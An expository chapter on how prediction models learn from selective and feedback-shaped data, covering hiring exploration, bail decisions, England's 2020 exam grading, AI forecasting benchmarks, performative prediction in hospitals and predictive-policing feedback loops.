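score(X) = Ê[Y|X; D] + αB(X; D),

B(X; D) = √[(X − X̄)′V⁻¹(X − X̄)].

Here Ê[Y|X; D] is the estimated probability that the company would hire the applicant after an interview, and X̄ is the average of the applicants' features. V is the sum of (Xⱼ − X̄)(Xⱼ − X̄)′ over the training records, so it measures how much each feature has varied. The weight α is 1.96, as in the confidence intervals above. The method is called an upper confidence bound (UCB).

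If the 2,617 records contained only one yes-or-no feature, and 4% of the people had it, the bonus αB would be about 0.19 for a new applicant who has it and 0.01 for one who does not. If half of the people had it, the bonus would be about 0.04 for everyone. In the real model the bonus depends on all the features together, so an unusual degree or career can raise it, as can race or gender.

Each model selected as many applicants as the recruiters had interviewed:

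| | Human screeners | Supervised model | UCB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of interviews | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of interviews | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hiring yield (hires per interview) | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The supervised model cut their already low share of interviews by more than half, while exploration raised it well above 13%. But the supervised model also selected more women than the recruiters did, so exploiting past data does not always narrow who gets selected.

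The yields for the two models are estimates because the company never interviewed many of the applicants they selected. Li and colleagues addressed this problem in three ways. First, they used only applicants the company had interviewed, and compared each model with a third model that imitated the recruiters. The company had hired 17.8% of the applicants who were only in the supervised model's top quarter, and 6.8% of those who were only in the imitation model's. For the UCB model, the same comparison gave 20.3% and 6.5%.

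The second method produced the yields in the table. It uses inverse propensity weighting, in which interviewed applicants represent similar applicants who were not interviewed. If recruiters interview one in 20 applicants of a certain kind, each one they interview counts as 20. The method is valid only if the recruiters did not use information missing from the data to pick the better candidates. Li and colleagues consider that plausible because the recruiters saw little more than the recorded application.

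The third method addressed that assumption. The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were much more lenient than others. If screeners were good at spotting hidden quality, the strict ones should have chosen better candidates, but the applicants they chose were no more likely to be hired. Among applicants who got an interview only because they had a lenient screener, Li and colleagues estimated that the company hired 8.5% of those with high UCB scores and 6.3% of those with low ones. The difference is in the same direction as the other results but is smaller than its margin of error.

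These results come from simulations on one company's past data. Neither model decided who was interviewed, and each could learn only from applicants whom it selected and the company had interviewed. Li and colleagues saw no evidence that either model learned during the 16 months, so the higher Black and Hispanic share came from the bonus rather than from anything learned about those applicants. To study learning, they ran another simulation in which Black applicants improved until the company would have hired all of them. The UCB model detected the change much sooner than the supervised model. When they simulated minority applicants getting worse instead, the UCB model selected far fewer of them.

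Being hired is also a proxy, and it may reflect managers' prejudices, like the ratings of job candidates in Suresh and Guttag's example. Li and colleagues accept this and interpret their results as improvements by the company's own standards. They had performance ratings for only a few hundred employees and found no sign in them that recruiters were passing over likely hires in favor of better workers.

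### Bail decisions and the human status quo

A model trained on records of past decisions can still improve on those decisions. In New York, judges setting bail are supposed to consider only whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model to predict this from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. They estimated that releasing defendants in order of predicted risk could reduce failures to appear by 24.7% with the same number in jail, or reduce jailing by 41.9% with no more failures.

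The labels covered only released defendants, because nobody knows whether jailed defendants would have returned to court. Kleinberg and colleagues worked around this in a 2017 working paper. Cases reached judges almost at random, so the researchers could start with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges and ask whom to jail next, which requires only recorded outcomes. The next most lenient fifth jailed an extra 6.6% of defendants and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. Jailing the same number in order of predicted risk would have reduced failures by 20.1%.

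The main estimates also involve releasing people whom judges had jailed, so they depend on assumptions about how those people would have behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues first assumed that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. They then assumed, as an extreme case, that everyone whom the most lenient judges would have jailed was certain to fail to appear. The model still achieved 58% of the estimated reduction in failures to appear and 44% of the estimated reduction in jailing.

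In another test, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on the judges' own decisions and used it to select for jail the defendants whom judges were most likely to jail. For the same 6.6-point increase in jailing, this reduced failures by 13.4%, compared with the judges' 9.9%. The researchers explain that the model did better than the judges it imitated because it kept their general pattern but removed much of the inconsistency between cases.

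Even the model that predicted risk preserved part of the status quo. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9% of the people the judges jailed and 90.1% of those the model would have jailed. Lowering that share required an explicit constraint, which reduced accuracy only slightly.

These figures also depend on judges following the model. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) reports a randomised trial of a different pretrial risk score. Showing the score to a judge did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and the score alone did worse than the judge. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such aids have so far had modest effects at most. Kleinberg and colleagues show that judges' past decisions could have been better, but a court that adopts a risk score may see little of that improvement.

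### The costs of exploring on people

The people who bear the downsides of exploration may not be the ones who benefit. In the hiring study, the company would have paid for some less promising interviews, while the applicants gained a chance of a job. Exploration in lending can do more serious harm, because a borrower who defaults can be left with debts and a damaged credit record. In a bail court, exploring would mean releasing people whom a judge would otherwise jail, and one of them might commit a crime against a stranger. Never exploring also harms people, though they are harder to see, including the nine-tenths of applicants in the lending example who would have repaid and never got the chance.

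Some methods explore by making decisions partly at random. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) cites earlier work showing that learning from selective labels requires this kind of exploration, which gives everyone some chance of a positive decision. Two people with identical records may then get different decisions, and an institution would have to justify that to the one it refused. An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule doesn't need randomness, but it may be illegal if its features include race, because it then treats applicants differently by race. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from their UCB model, the Black and Hispanic share of interviews fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' 9.4%.

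Institutions can learn something without experimenting on anyone. Valdrighi and colleagues propose assigning each rejected person a range of possible repayment probabilities and training the model against the worst case. The narrower the ranges, the closer the model is guaranteed to be to the one that complete data would give. When some judges or recruiters are more lenient than others, the records also include outcomes for people whom a stricter colleague would have turned away. They include no outcomes for people whom every decision-maker rejects, and few for those whom they almost always reject. If recruiters interview one in a thousand applicants of some kind, any estimate for all thousand depends on that one person's result.

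## Testing on past data: how accuracy and continuity are related

After choosing a loss and a target, a builder usually has several candidate models and chooses between them by testing them on held-out data, which are records left out of training. If those records come from a later period than the training data, the test is called a back-test. For example, a builder might train exam models on results up to 2018 and test how well each one predicts the 2019 results. A model gets credit in this test for predicting changes that happened by 2019, but not for predicting later ones.

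### Why back-tests favour continuity

Features whose relation to the outcome has been stable for years have an advantage in a back-test. Students' earlier grades have long predicted their exam results, so a model can learn that relation precisely, and it will probably still hold in the test year. A teaching method that two schools adopted last year might matter more for next year's results, but the records contain few examples of it, so any estimate of its effect will be noisy. A builder who compares models by accuracy will tend to keep the earlier grades and drop the teaching method.

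Back-tests can also favour forecasters who rule out a break with the past. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance of a break, such as a reform that makes old exam results a poor guide to new ones. One forecaster correctly says 5% each year, and another says 0%. The probability of ten years without a break is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Over ten such years, the total log loss is 10 × (−log 0.95) = 0.51 for the forecaster who said 5% and zero for the one who said 0%, so a back-test picks the wrong forecaster. If a break does occur, the forecaster who said 0% has an infinite loss, but that comes too late to help anyone who relied on the forecast.

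Counting past frequencies leads to the same mistake, because an event that has never happened has a frequency of zero. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore rejected past frequencies as a baseline for forecasts of record-breaking weather.

### The "same as last time" baseline

The simplest forecast that assumes continuity is that the next value will equal the last one. Forecasters call this the persistence baseline, and it is often hard to beat. If a quantity changes each day by an unpredictable amount that averages zero, today's value is the mean of tomorrow's possible values, which makes it the forecast with the lowest expected squared error. The daily closing values of share indexes come close to this pattern, so *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) argues that a neural network's error on such data is uninformative unless readers can compare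 it with the baseline's error.

A forecast can draw on the past by repeating the latest value or by using the long-run average. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares these two methods for predicting how language models will score on standard tests. Using the latest score instead of the average of all past scores reduced the error by about a third in yearly forecasts and about a fifth in monthly ones. In the monthly forecasts, every dedicated time-series method was more accurate still. The more accurate forecasts in this comparison gave less weight to the distant past.

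Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, used persistence as the zero point of a scale. They collected records of 682 training runs, each of which tracks some measure of a machine-learning model's performance as its training proceeds. Forecasters saw the first 20% of a run, along with its settings, description and code, and predicted the rest. Their skill score is

S = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of repeating the last value),

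with the ratio averaged over many runs. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast worse than persistence scores below 0.

On smooth curves, where a model's loss falls steadily, the best language model scored 0.66, meaning its error was about a third of the baseline's. The best curve-fitting method, which used only the numbers, scored 0.62. On the noisier curves from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, the corresponding scores were 0.43 and 0.13, and most methods barely beat persistence. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail. Gradual change already under way was fairly easy to forecast, but a breakdown that had not yet shown up in the curve was much harder.

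### England's 2020 exam grades

In March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus pandemic. Students were to receive the grades they would most likely have achieved. The education secretary directed Ofqual, England's exam regulator, to keep the distribution of grades similar to that of previous years. Continuity at the national level was therefore a political decision made before any comparison of models. Ofqual still had to work out how to share the grades among schools and students.

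In *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), Ofqual describes testing several statistical models on data from earlier years. It says it chose the model that predicted students' grades most accurately without systematically affecting groups with protected characteristics, such as sex or ethnicity. It also considered whether the four exam boards could apply the model consistently and whether it could explain the model to schools.

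Teachers submitted a grade for each student in each subject and ranked the students who had the same grade. The chosen model, Direct Centre Performance, relied mainly on the rankings. A class of 20 students taking one A level, an exam for 18-year-olds, shows how it worked.

The calculation starts with the grades that the school's students achieved in the subject over the previous three years. It then adjusts these for differences between the GCSE results of those students and this year's class. (GCSEs are the exams students take at 16.) National data show how students with given GCSE results tend to do in the subject. Suppose these data predict an A*, the top grade, for 8% of the school's past students but only 5% of this year's class. The adjustment is 5 − 8 = −3 percentage points, so if 10% of the past students actually achieved an A*, the model predicts 7% this year.

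The table uses made-up numbers to repeat this for every grade down to U (a fail). It converts the predicted shares into a running total of students, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Grade | Past share | Adjustment (points) | Predicted share | Running total of students | Students given this grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 10% | −3 | 7% | 1.4 | 1 |
| A | 20% | −3 | 17% | 4.8 | 4 |
| B | 30% | −1 | 29% | 10.6 | 6 |
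| C | 25% | +2 | 27% | 16.0 | 5 |
| D | 10% | +3 | 13% | 18.6 | 3 |
| E | 5% | +1 | 6% | 19.8 | 1 |
| U | 0% | +1 | 1% | 20.0 | 0 |

Finally, the model assigns the grades in order of the teachers' ranking. The top student gets the A*, the next four get As, and so on down to the last-ranked student, who gets an E. For a class of this size, the model does not use the grades that the teachers submitted. If the teachers thought that three students deserved an A*, two of them would still get an A.

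FFT Education Datalab, a research group that analyses school data, published part of a real calculation for a class of 27. In the previous three years, 12.5% of the school's students had got an A* in the subject. The adjustment lowered this by 6.79 percentage points to 5.71%, and one student got an A*. None had failed in those years, but the model predicted a U (a fail) for 2.30% of the class, or about 0.6 of a student, and one student got a U. Schools did not know the exact rounding rule, partly because a further step moved some students near a grade boundary to bring the national results into line.

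FFT Education Datalab also objected that the adjustment ignored a school's record of doing better than its students' GCSE results would predict. This objection is less serious than it sounds, because the school's past grades already reflect that record, and the adjustment is zero if the new class has the same GCSE results as earlier ones. A school that had recently improved had a stronger complaint, because the calculation averaged its recent results with its weaker older ones and did not project the improvement forward.

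Ofqual gave teachers' grades more weight when a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, taking the current and past classes together, and it left the teachers' grades unchanged for the very smallest classes. Teachers tended to be optimistic, so students in small classes benefited. That probably helps explain why results rose more at fee-paying schools, where small classes are common. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at those schools and by 2.0 points at state comprehensives.

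### What Ofqual's back-test could measure

Ofqual back-tested the model on the 2019 results. In 51 of the 55 A-level subjects it tested, the prediction was within one grade of the actual result for more than 90% of students. The same was true of only 12 of the 22 GCSE subjects, although in English and mathematics the figure was above 99%. Ofqual considered this accuracy broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary exam marking.

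"Within one grade" is a generous standard. Giving every student a B would have met it about two-thirds of the time in 2019, because about that share of A-level grades were an A, B or C. Exact matches were much less common, and a single grade can decide whether a student gets a university place. The A-level figures also left out schools with fewer than 10 students in the subject, where prediction is hardest.

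The test also used better information than the model would have in 2020. Teachers had not ranked their students in 2019, so Ofqual ranked them by their results in the same exams the model was supposed to predict. Teachers' rankings are good but not perfect. In the research Ofqual reviewed, the correlation between teachers' estimates and actual grades was between 0.76 and 0.85.

Even with real rankings, the test would have favoured a model that tied schools to their past results, because most schools' results change little from year to year. The errors fall on students whose results would have departed from their school's record. If nobody at a school had ever got an A* in a subject, and the new class had similar GCSE results to earlier ones, its best student could get an A* only through the final boundary step. There are few such students, so their wrong grades hardly affect average accuracy.

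Ofqual nevertheless had good reasons not to accept the teachers' grades unchanged. Those grades would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally estimated what students would achieve on a good day, but every year some students have a bad one. Some schools were also more optimistic than others, so accepting every estimate would have penalised students whose teachers had been strict. Lowering all the teachers' grades by the same amount would have corrected the national figures but not the unfairness between schools.

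Ofqual needed evidence about each school to correct for differences between schools, and past results were the obvious source. 96.4% of calculated grades were within one grade of the teacher's, and the share at A or above rose by 2.4 percentage points from 2019. These arguments support adjusting the teachers' grades, but they do not establish how closely a school's results should have to follow its past.

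On 17 August, four days after A-level students received their results, the government and Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades following widespread protest. Students got their teachers' grades instead, or the calculated grade if it was higher. Because the exams never took place, nobody can say which set of grades was more accurate.

### When accurate forecasts predict change

Ofqual's model tied schools to their past because its inputs included little evidence of change. GCSE results were the exception, and the model predicted better A-level grades for a class whose GCSE results were better than those of earlier classes. In general, the best forecast under log loss is the probability of change given all the available evidence, and that probability can be close to 100%.

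The probabilistic weather models discussed earlier, for example, can forecast record heat. Wessel and colleagues evaluated forecasts of the weather in 2022. Three days ahead, the number of heat records that occurred was 0.97 times the number implied by WeatherNext 2's forecasts, so the model slightly overpredicted records. The ratio for the physics-based ensemble was 1.48, so it predicted far too few.

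A forecaster can even predict a change that has not begun, if it has evidence about the cause. Zhao and colleagues compared pairs of training runs that differed in a code change. The change took effect only after the part of the curve that the forecasters saw. Predicting that the leading run would stay ahead was correct for 46% of the pairs. Two language models that read a description of the code change ordered all 36 pairs correctly.

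AI systems have also become good at forecasting world events. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August 2026. They finished first and second in September, the first win for an AI, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026).

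In a separate Metaculus comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within the range of chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every AI system.

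A forecaster can score well without being able to predict change, because on many questions nothing changes. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026) studied 65 questions about whether one side in the war in Ukraine would control a particular place by a certain date. Only three resolved "yes", so someone who always answered "no" would have been right 95% of the time. To find out whether AI forecasters lean towards continuity, we have to look at the direction of their errors.

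### Whether AI forecasters expect too little change

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports a finding that looks like evidence of such a lean. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, uses questions from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. Language models receive the current price and recent news, then give their own probability. In a sample of 100 events, the models mostly gave less extreme probabilities than the market, which Yang and colleagues call conservative.

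A forecaster can be cautious about probabilities and still expect change. Suppose the market gives a mayor a 95% chance of losing office, and a model gives 85%. The model's forecast is more cautious, but it still predicts a change. If the market puts the chance of defeat at 5% and the model puts it at 15%, the model's forecast is again more cautious, and it gives change a higher probability than the market does. Most large changes are unlikely in any given month, so moving every forecast towards 50% would often make a forecaster expect more change.

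The comparison also covers only events that happened. Where the market price was high, a model that moved all its forecasts towards 50% would look the same as one that lowered them all. Telling them apart requires forecasts for events that did not happen. Sport made up 76% of the events in the full benchmark, and there is often no status quo to predict in sport. It is also unclear whether the models were too cautious, since GPT-5's calibration error over all 1,367 events was 0.042, lower than the market's 0.069.

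Khandoga and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing language models with a no-change baseline. The models forecast the market price up to seven days ahead, and the baseline was the current price. When English-language news moved a forecast upward, towards the capture of a place, the move was in the wrong direction 64–72% of the time. The three models that could not have known the outcomes expected too much change, at least in that direction. All three did worse than the baseline overall but beat it when the upward forecasts were excluded.

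A fourth model, whose training data extended past the events, made the same mistake just as often, so the news coverage was probably the cause. The study compared forecasts with the market price, not with who ended up controlling the place. The market itself overestimated the chance of Russian capture by 3.5 percentage points, so the models' error would probably look larger if measured against actual outcomes. News did not harm forecasts about diplomacy in the same way.

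Simulated data allow a cleaner test, because the researcher decides how strongly each value depends on the last. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, showed language models at least 40 values from the process

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where μ is a constant, εₜ is random noise and ρ measures persistence. If ρ is 0, the last value contains no information about the next, and the best forecast is the long-run average. If ρ is 1 and μ is 0, the best forecast is the last value. The smaller models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, made forecasts that implied a higher ρ than the true one, so they relied too much on "same as last time". The larger models were about right. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

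*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a related error in a similar experiment. When ρ was 0, a language model's forecast ended up about 4.6 points too high on average for every 10 points the model raised it after seeing a new value. When ρ was 1, the excess was 2.6 points. The error can count as too much change or too little, depending on the baseline. If a series usually stays near 50 and the latest value is 70, a forecast of 60 is too small a change from the latest value but too large a change from the average.

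The evidence conflicts on the separate question of whether language models prefer the status quo when they make choices. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites one study in which models preferred change on average and another in which they preferred the status quo.

Forecasters seem to have expected too little change in AI itself. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. For example, in the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. One example is weak evidence, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. Repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence, though Alexander notes that some experts see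 no general problem.

Human forecasters made this mistake too, and AI systems may have learned some of their biases from people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between the forecasting biases of language models and those of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release.

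## Deploying and retraining: when predictions shape the data

The outcomes in a back-test occurred before anyone could act on the model's predictions. Once an institution uses a model, its predictions can change the outcomes being predicted. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it predicts the applicant is likely to default. The higher payments then make a default more likely.

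A prediction can also prevent the outcome it describes. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions in hospitals. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, staff may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient at home.

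Somebody will probably investigate a self-negating forecast because it looks like a mistake, whereas a self-fulfilling one looks like a success. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that this makes self-fulfilling forecasts distinctively troubling, because neither people nor machines get any signal of an error when a prediction comes true. They recount a 1960s school experiment in which researchers told teachers that certain pupils were about to make remarkable intellectual gains. The researchers had picked those pupils at random, about 20% of the school, but eight months later the pupils had gained more on an IQ test than their classmates. Anyone who had checked the forecasts against the test results would have concluded that the researchers could spot talent, although later researchers caution against overstating the size of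 such effects.

### A harmful policy with a better AUC

Hospitals usually judge a prediction model by its discrimination and its calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a random patient who had the outcome scored higher than a random patient who did not, with ties counting as half. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 30% of patients given a 30% chance have the outcome.

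*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how a hospital could harm patients while its model's AUC improves. In the paper's example, radiotherapy for patients in the last stage of cancer has side effects, so a hospital decides to reserve it for those who a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

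Suppose half of a hospital's patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing tumours, and the hospital used to treat them all. Six months later, 60% of the slow-growing group and 40% of the fast-growing group were still alive. A model trained on these records predicts exactly those survival rates. The hospital now treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%, so it stops treating the fast-growing group, and their survival rate falls to 20%.

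| | Everyone treated | Only the slow-growing group treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing group: predicted and actual survival | 60% and 60% | 60% and 60% |
| Fast-growing group: predicted and actual survival | 40% and 40% | 40% and 20% |
| Survival among all patients | 50% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC is the chance that a random survivor has a higher score than a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. At first, 60% of survivors had slow-growing tumours and 60% of those who died had fast-growing ones. The survivor had the higher score in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs and the scores tied in 48%, so the AUC was 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60. After the change, 75% of survivors had slow-growing tumours and two-thirds of those who died had fast-growing ones. The survivor then had the higher score in 50% of pairs and tied in about 42%, for an AUC of 0.71. The model ranks patients better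 because the hospital has widened the survival gap between the two tumour types.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen quite generally in a simple setting. The treatment, the outcome and the model's one feature each have only two values. The hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, and now treats only the group whose predicted probability is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same. Under these assumptions, if the treatment helps both groups and the hospital reserves it for the one with the better outlook, the AUC cannot fall, whatever it was before. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the other group is worse off because it loses a treatment that helped it. In simulations, the AUC rose by more than 0.1 under some harmful policies, even when the treatment did not work much better in one group than in the other.

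"Harm" here means a worse result on the outcome the model predicts. The untreated patients also avoid side effects, which survival figures leave out, and some might prefer that. Weighing this trade-off requires predicting each patient's survival with and without treatment, which the model doesn't do.

The change does show up in calibration, because the model still gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival when only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result from this: if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has changed no group's outcomes. Each group's prediction must equal its survival rate before deployment, and the same prediction must equal its survival rate afterwards, so the two rates are equal. Either the group's treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect. In this setting, a model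 can therefore meet a hospital's requirement for stable calibration only if using it leaves every group's outcomes unchanged.

### What to monitor instead

A loss of calibration shows that outcomes have changed, but not whether they have improved. In the reverse of the example, the hospital at first treats nobody, and 60% of one group and 20% of the other survive. It then gives a new treatment to the high-risk group, whose survival rises from 20% to 40%. The AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.60 and the forecasts for that group become wrong, although more patients survive. Someone who looked only at the model's performance might withdraw the model.

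In the two-group setting, a change in the AUC can be interpreted only by someone who knows whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now:

| Who gets the treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
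| Patients with a good outlook | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

Real hospitals rarely start from treating everyone or no one, and their models use many features, so the table can't replace measuring what happens to patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend monitoring changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes, including in subgroups the hospital specifies in advance. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment can still mislead, because other policies may have changed at the same time or survival may already have been rising.

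The best evidence would come from a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly gives some doctors or other care-givers access to the model. In the radiotherapy example, 40% of patients whose doctors had the model would survive, compared with 50% of the others. A general improvement in cancer care would affect both groups. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European regulators also call for monitoring after deployment, but their guidance focuses on predictive performance.

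### Retraining until the model stops changing

When a deployed model's forecasts go wrong, developers usually retrain it on newer data. If the hospital did this, the new model would predict a 20% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. The hospital would go on withholding radiotherapy from them, 20% would survive, and retraining again would change nothing. The forecasts would be calibrated again and the AUC would still be 0.71, but the patients would be no better off. The latest records would also include nobody with a fast-growing tumour who had received radiotherapy, so the hospital could not use them to find the mistake.

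Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. If θ stands for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data after its deployment, a stable model satisfies

θ_stable = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with cases Z drawn from D(θ_stable).

The distribution in this definition stays fixed while θ varies. A performatively optimal model instead has the lowest loss when each candidate is evaluated on the data it would produce if deployed, so the distribution changes with θ.

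Repeated retraining can settle on a forecast that does not have the lowest possible error. In a version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. A forecast of 50% makes the chance 60%, and each additional percentage point in the forecast raises the chance by 0.2 points. A model trained on the first results forecasts 60%, which raises the chance to 62%. Retraining then gives a forecast of 62%, which raises the chance to 62.4%, and the process settles when both reach 62.5%. However, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 66.7%, even though the chance of heads is then only 63.3%. This exaggerated forecast has a lower error because it moves the chance further from 50%, which makes the coin easier to predict. This raises the question of whether training can reward a model for influencing outcomes.

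Retraining does not always lead to a stable model. Suppose all drivers avoid a road when an app gives it at least a 50% chance of a traffic jam, and all take it otherwise. If the app forecasts a jam, the road stays clear. A model retrained on that day's data forecasts a clear road, so everyone takes it and causes a jam. Each new model fits the latest data perfectly, but its forecast is always wrong because drivers react to it.

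Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and curves upward strongly enough, and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) extends the guarantee to a broader class of problems by training on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one.

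### How long the first model's influence lasts

Many systems influence their data strongly, which the original theorem does not cover. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video. It displays the videos with the longest predicted times more prominently, so people watch them for longer. The average outcome has one part that depends on the model and one that does not:

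E[Y|X] = αf*(X) + βfₜ(X).

Here fₜ is the model in use in round t, and β is the strength of its influence. The function f* is the "stable signal", such as the quality of the video, and α is its weight.

The platform trains the next model by minimising squared error plus a penalty δ on large predictions. For videos with features X, it chooses the prediction a that minimises the average of (a − Y)² + δa². Write m for the average outcome above. The derivative with respect to a is 2(a − m) + 2δa, which is zero when a = m/(1 + δ). The next model is therefore

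fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ)/(1 + δ).

If δ = 0 and β is between 0 and 1, the predictions approach αf*/(1 − β), and each round multiplies the remaining gap by β. The first model's influence halves in about 2 rounds if β = 0.7 and in about 14 if β = 0.95.

Suppose that α = 0.3 and β = 0.7, and that two videos are equally good, with f* = 10 minutes for both. The first model predicts 10 minutes for one and only 2 for the other. The underrated video's prediction rises to 4.4 minutes, then to 6.1 and 7.3, and approaches 10. If the model's influence does not change between rounds, the platform can calculate this final value after two rounds instead of waiting. The prediction rose by 2.4 minutes in the first round and 1.68 in the second, so β is 1.68/2.4 = 0.7, and the platform can calculate the final value from β and the predictions.

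If β is 1 or more, the predictions never settle without a penalty. Hardt shows that a penalty with δ greater than β − 1 makes them settle. The penalty also shrinks the predictions, so they are too small but stay in the right proportion to one another. Hardt concludes that even if a click depends 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on the item's quality, retraining eventually settles on quality.

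This is good evidence that feedback need not lock in the first model's predictions. But the same arithmetic implies a delay when the world changes. If viewers' tastes shift suddenly, the old predictions fade at the same rate as the first model's did, so at β = 0.95 the system needs about 14 rounds to make up half the difference. That is two weeks for a platform that retrains daily and 14 years for an institution that retrains annually.

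The conclusion about quality also requires the model to influence all items equally. Suppose that the stable part of the outcome, αf*, is 3 minutes for each of two videos, but β is 0.7 for one and 0.4 for the other. The predictions settle at 10 minutes and 5 minutes. Hardt's equations allow β to vary between items, and they show that the final ranking can then differ from the ranking by stable signal.

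The result also requires that no kind of case disappear from the data, though Hardt allows the model to change how common each kind is. A lender that rejects every applicant of a certain kind breaks this condition, and so does the hospital that no longer treats fast-growing tumours, if it wants to learn how well treatment works.

The most important limit is that retraining can remove an earlier model's influence while leaving an older injustice in place. The signal in f* is stable in the sense that it does not depend on the model, but it may still be unfair or not worth preserving. For example, discrimination by doctors may have contributed to the lower medical costs of Black patients in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues. To the extent that this discrimination occurs regardless of what the software predicts, its effect on costs is part of f*, and retraining would converge on it.

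### Predictive policing

Some police forces use software to predict where crime will occur, and send patrols there. The patrols record crimes that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, and those records become training data. As King and Mertens point out, this can make a prediction of high recorded crime come true even if the amount of crime stays the same.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model the process with an urn. Red balls represent recorded incidents in area A, and black balls represent those in area B. Each day, a ball is drawn at random, and the only officer goes to the area it represents. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn, but no ball is added for the other area.

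If both areas have the same crime rate, the officer should spend half the time in each. Instead, the long-run split is random, and its distribution depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn starts with. If it starts with one of each, every split is equally likely. If it starts with many balls, representing a long history of incidents, the split barely changes. In the study's data, the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most incidents had 609 and 379. If their crime rates were equal and the urn started with those numbers, the first area's share of patrols would most likely stay within about three percentage points of its initial 62%.

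If the rates differ even slightly, the model exaggerates the difference. With crime rates of 10% in area A and 11% in area B, all patrols eventually go to B, although its share in proportion to the crime rates would be only 52%. An area with more recorded incidents gets more visits, and each visit to B is more likely to add a record than a visit to A, so the ratio of B's records to A's grows without limit.

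Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. They serve as Hardt's stable signal. If reports and discoveries have equal weight and both reflect the true crime rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives area B 53.6% of patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. The distortion is larger when the areas differ more. The same formula would give the busier of the two Oakland areas about 60% of patrols instead of its fair share of 56.7%.

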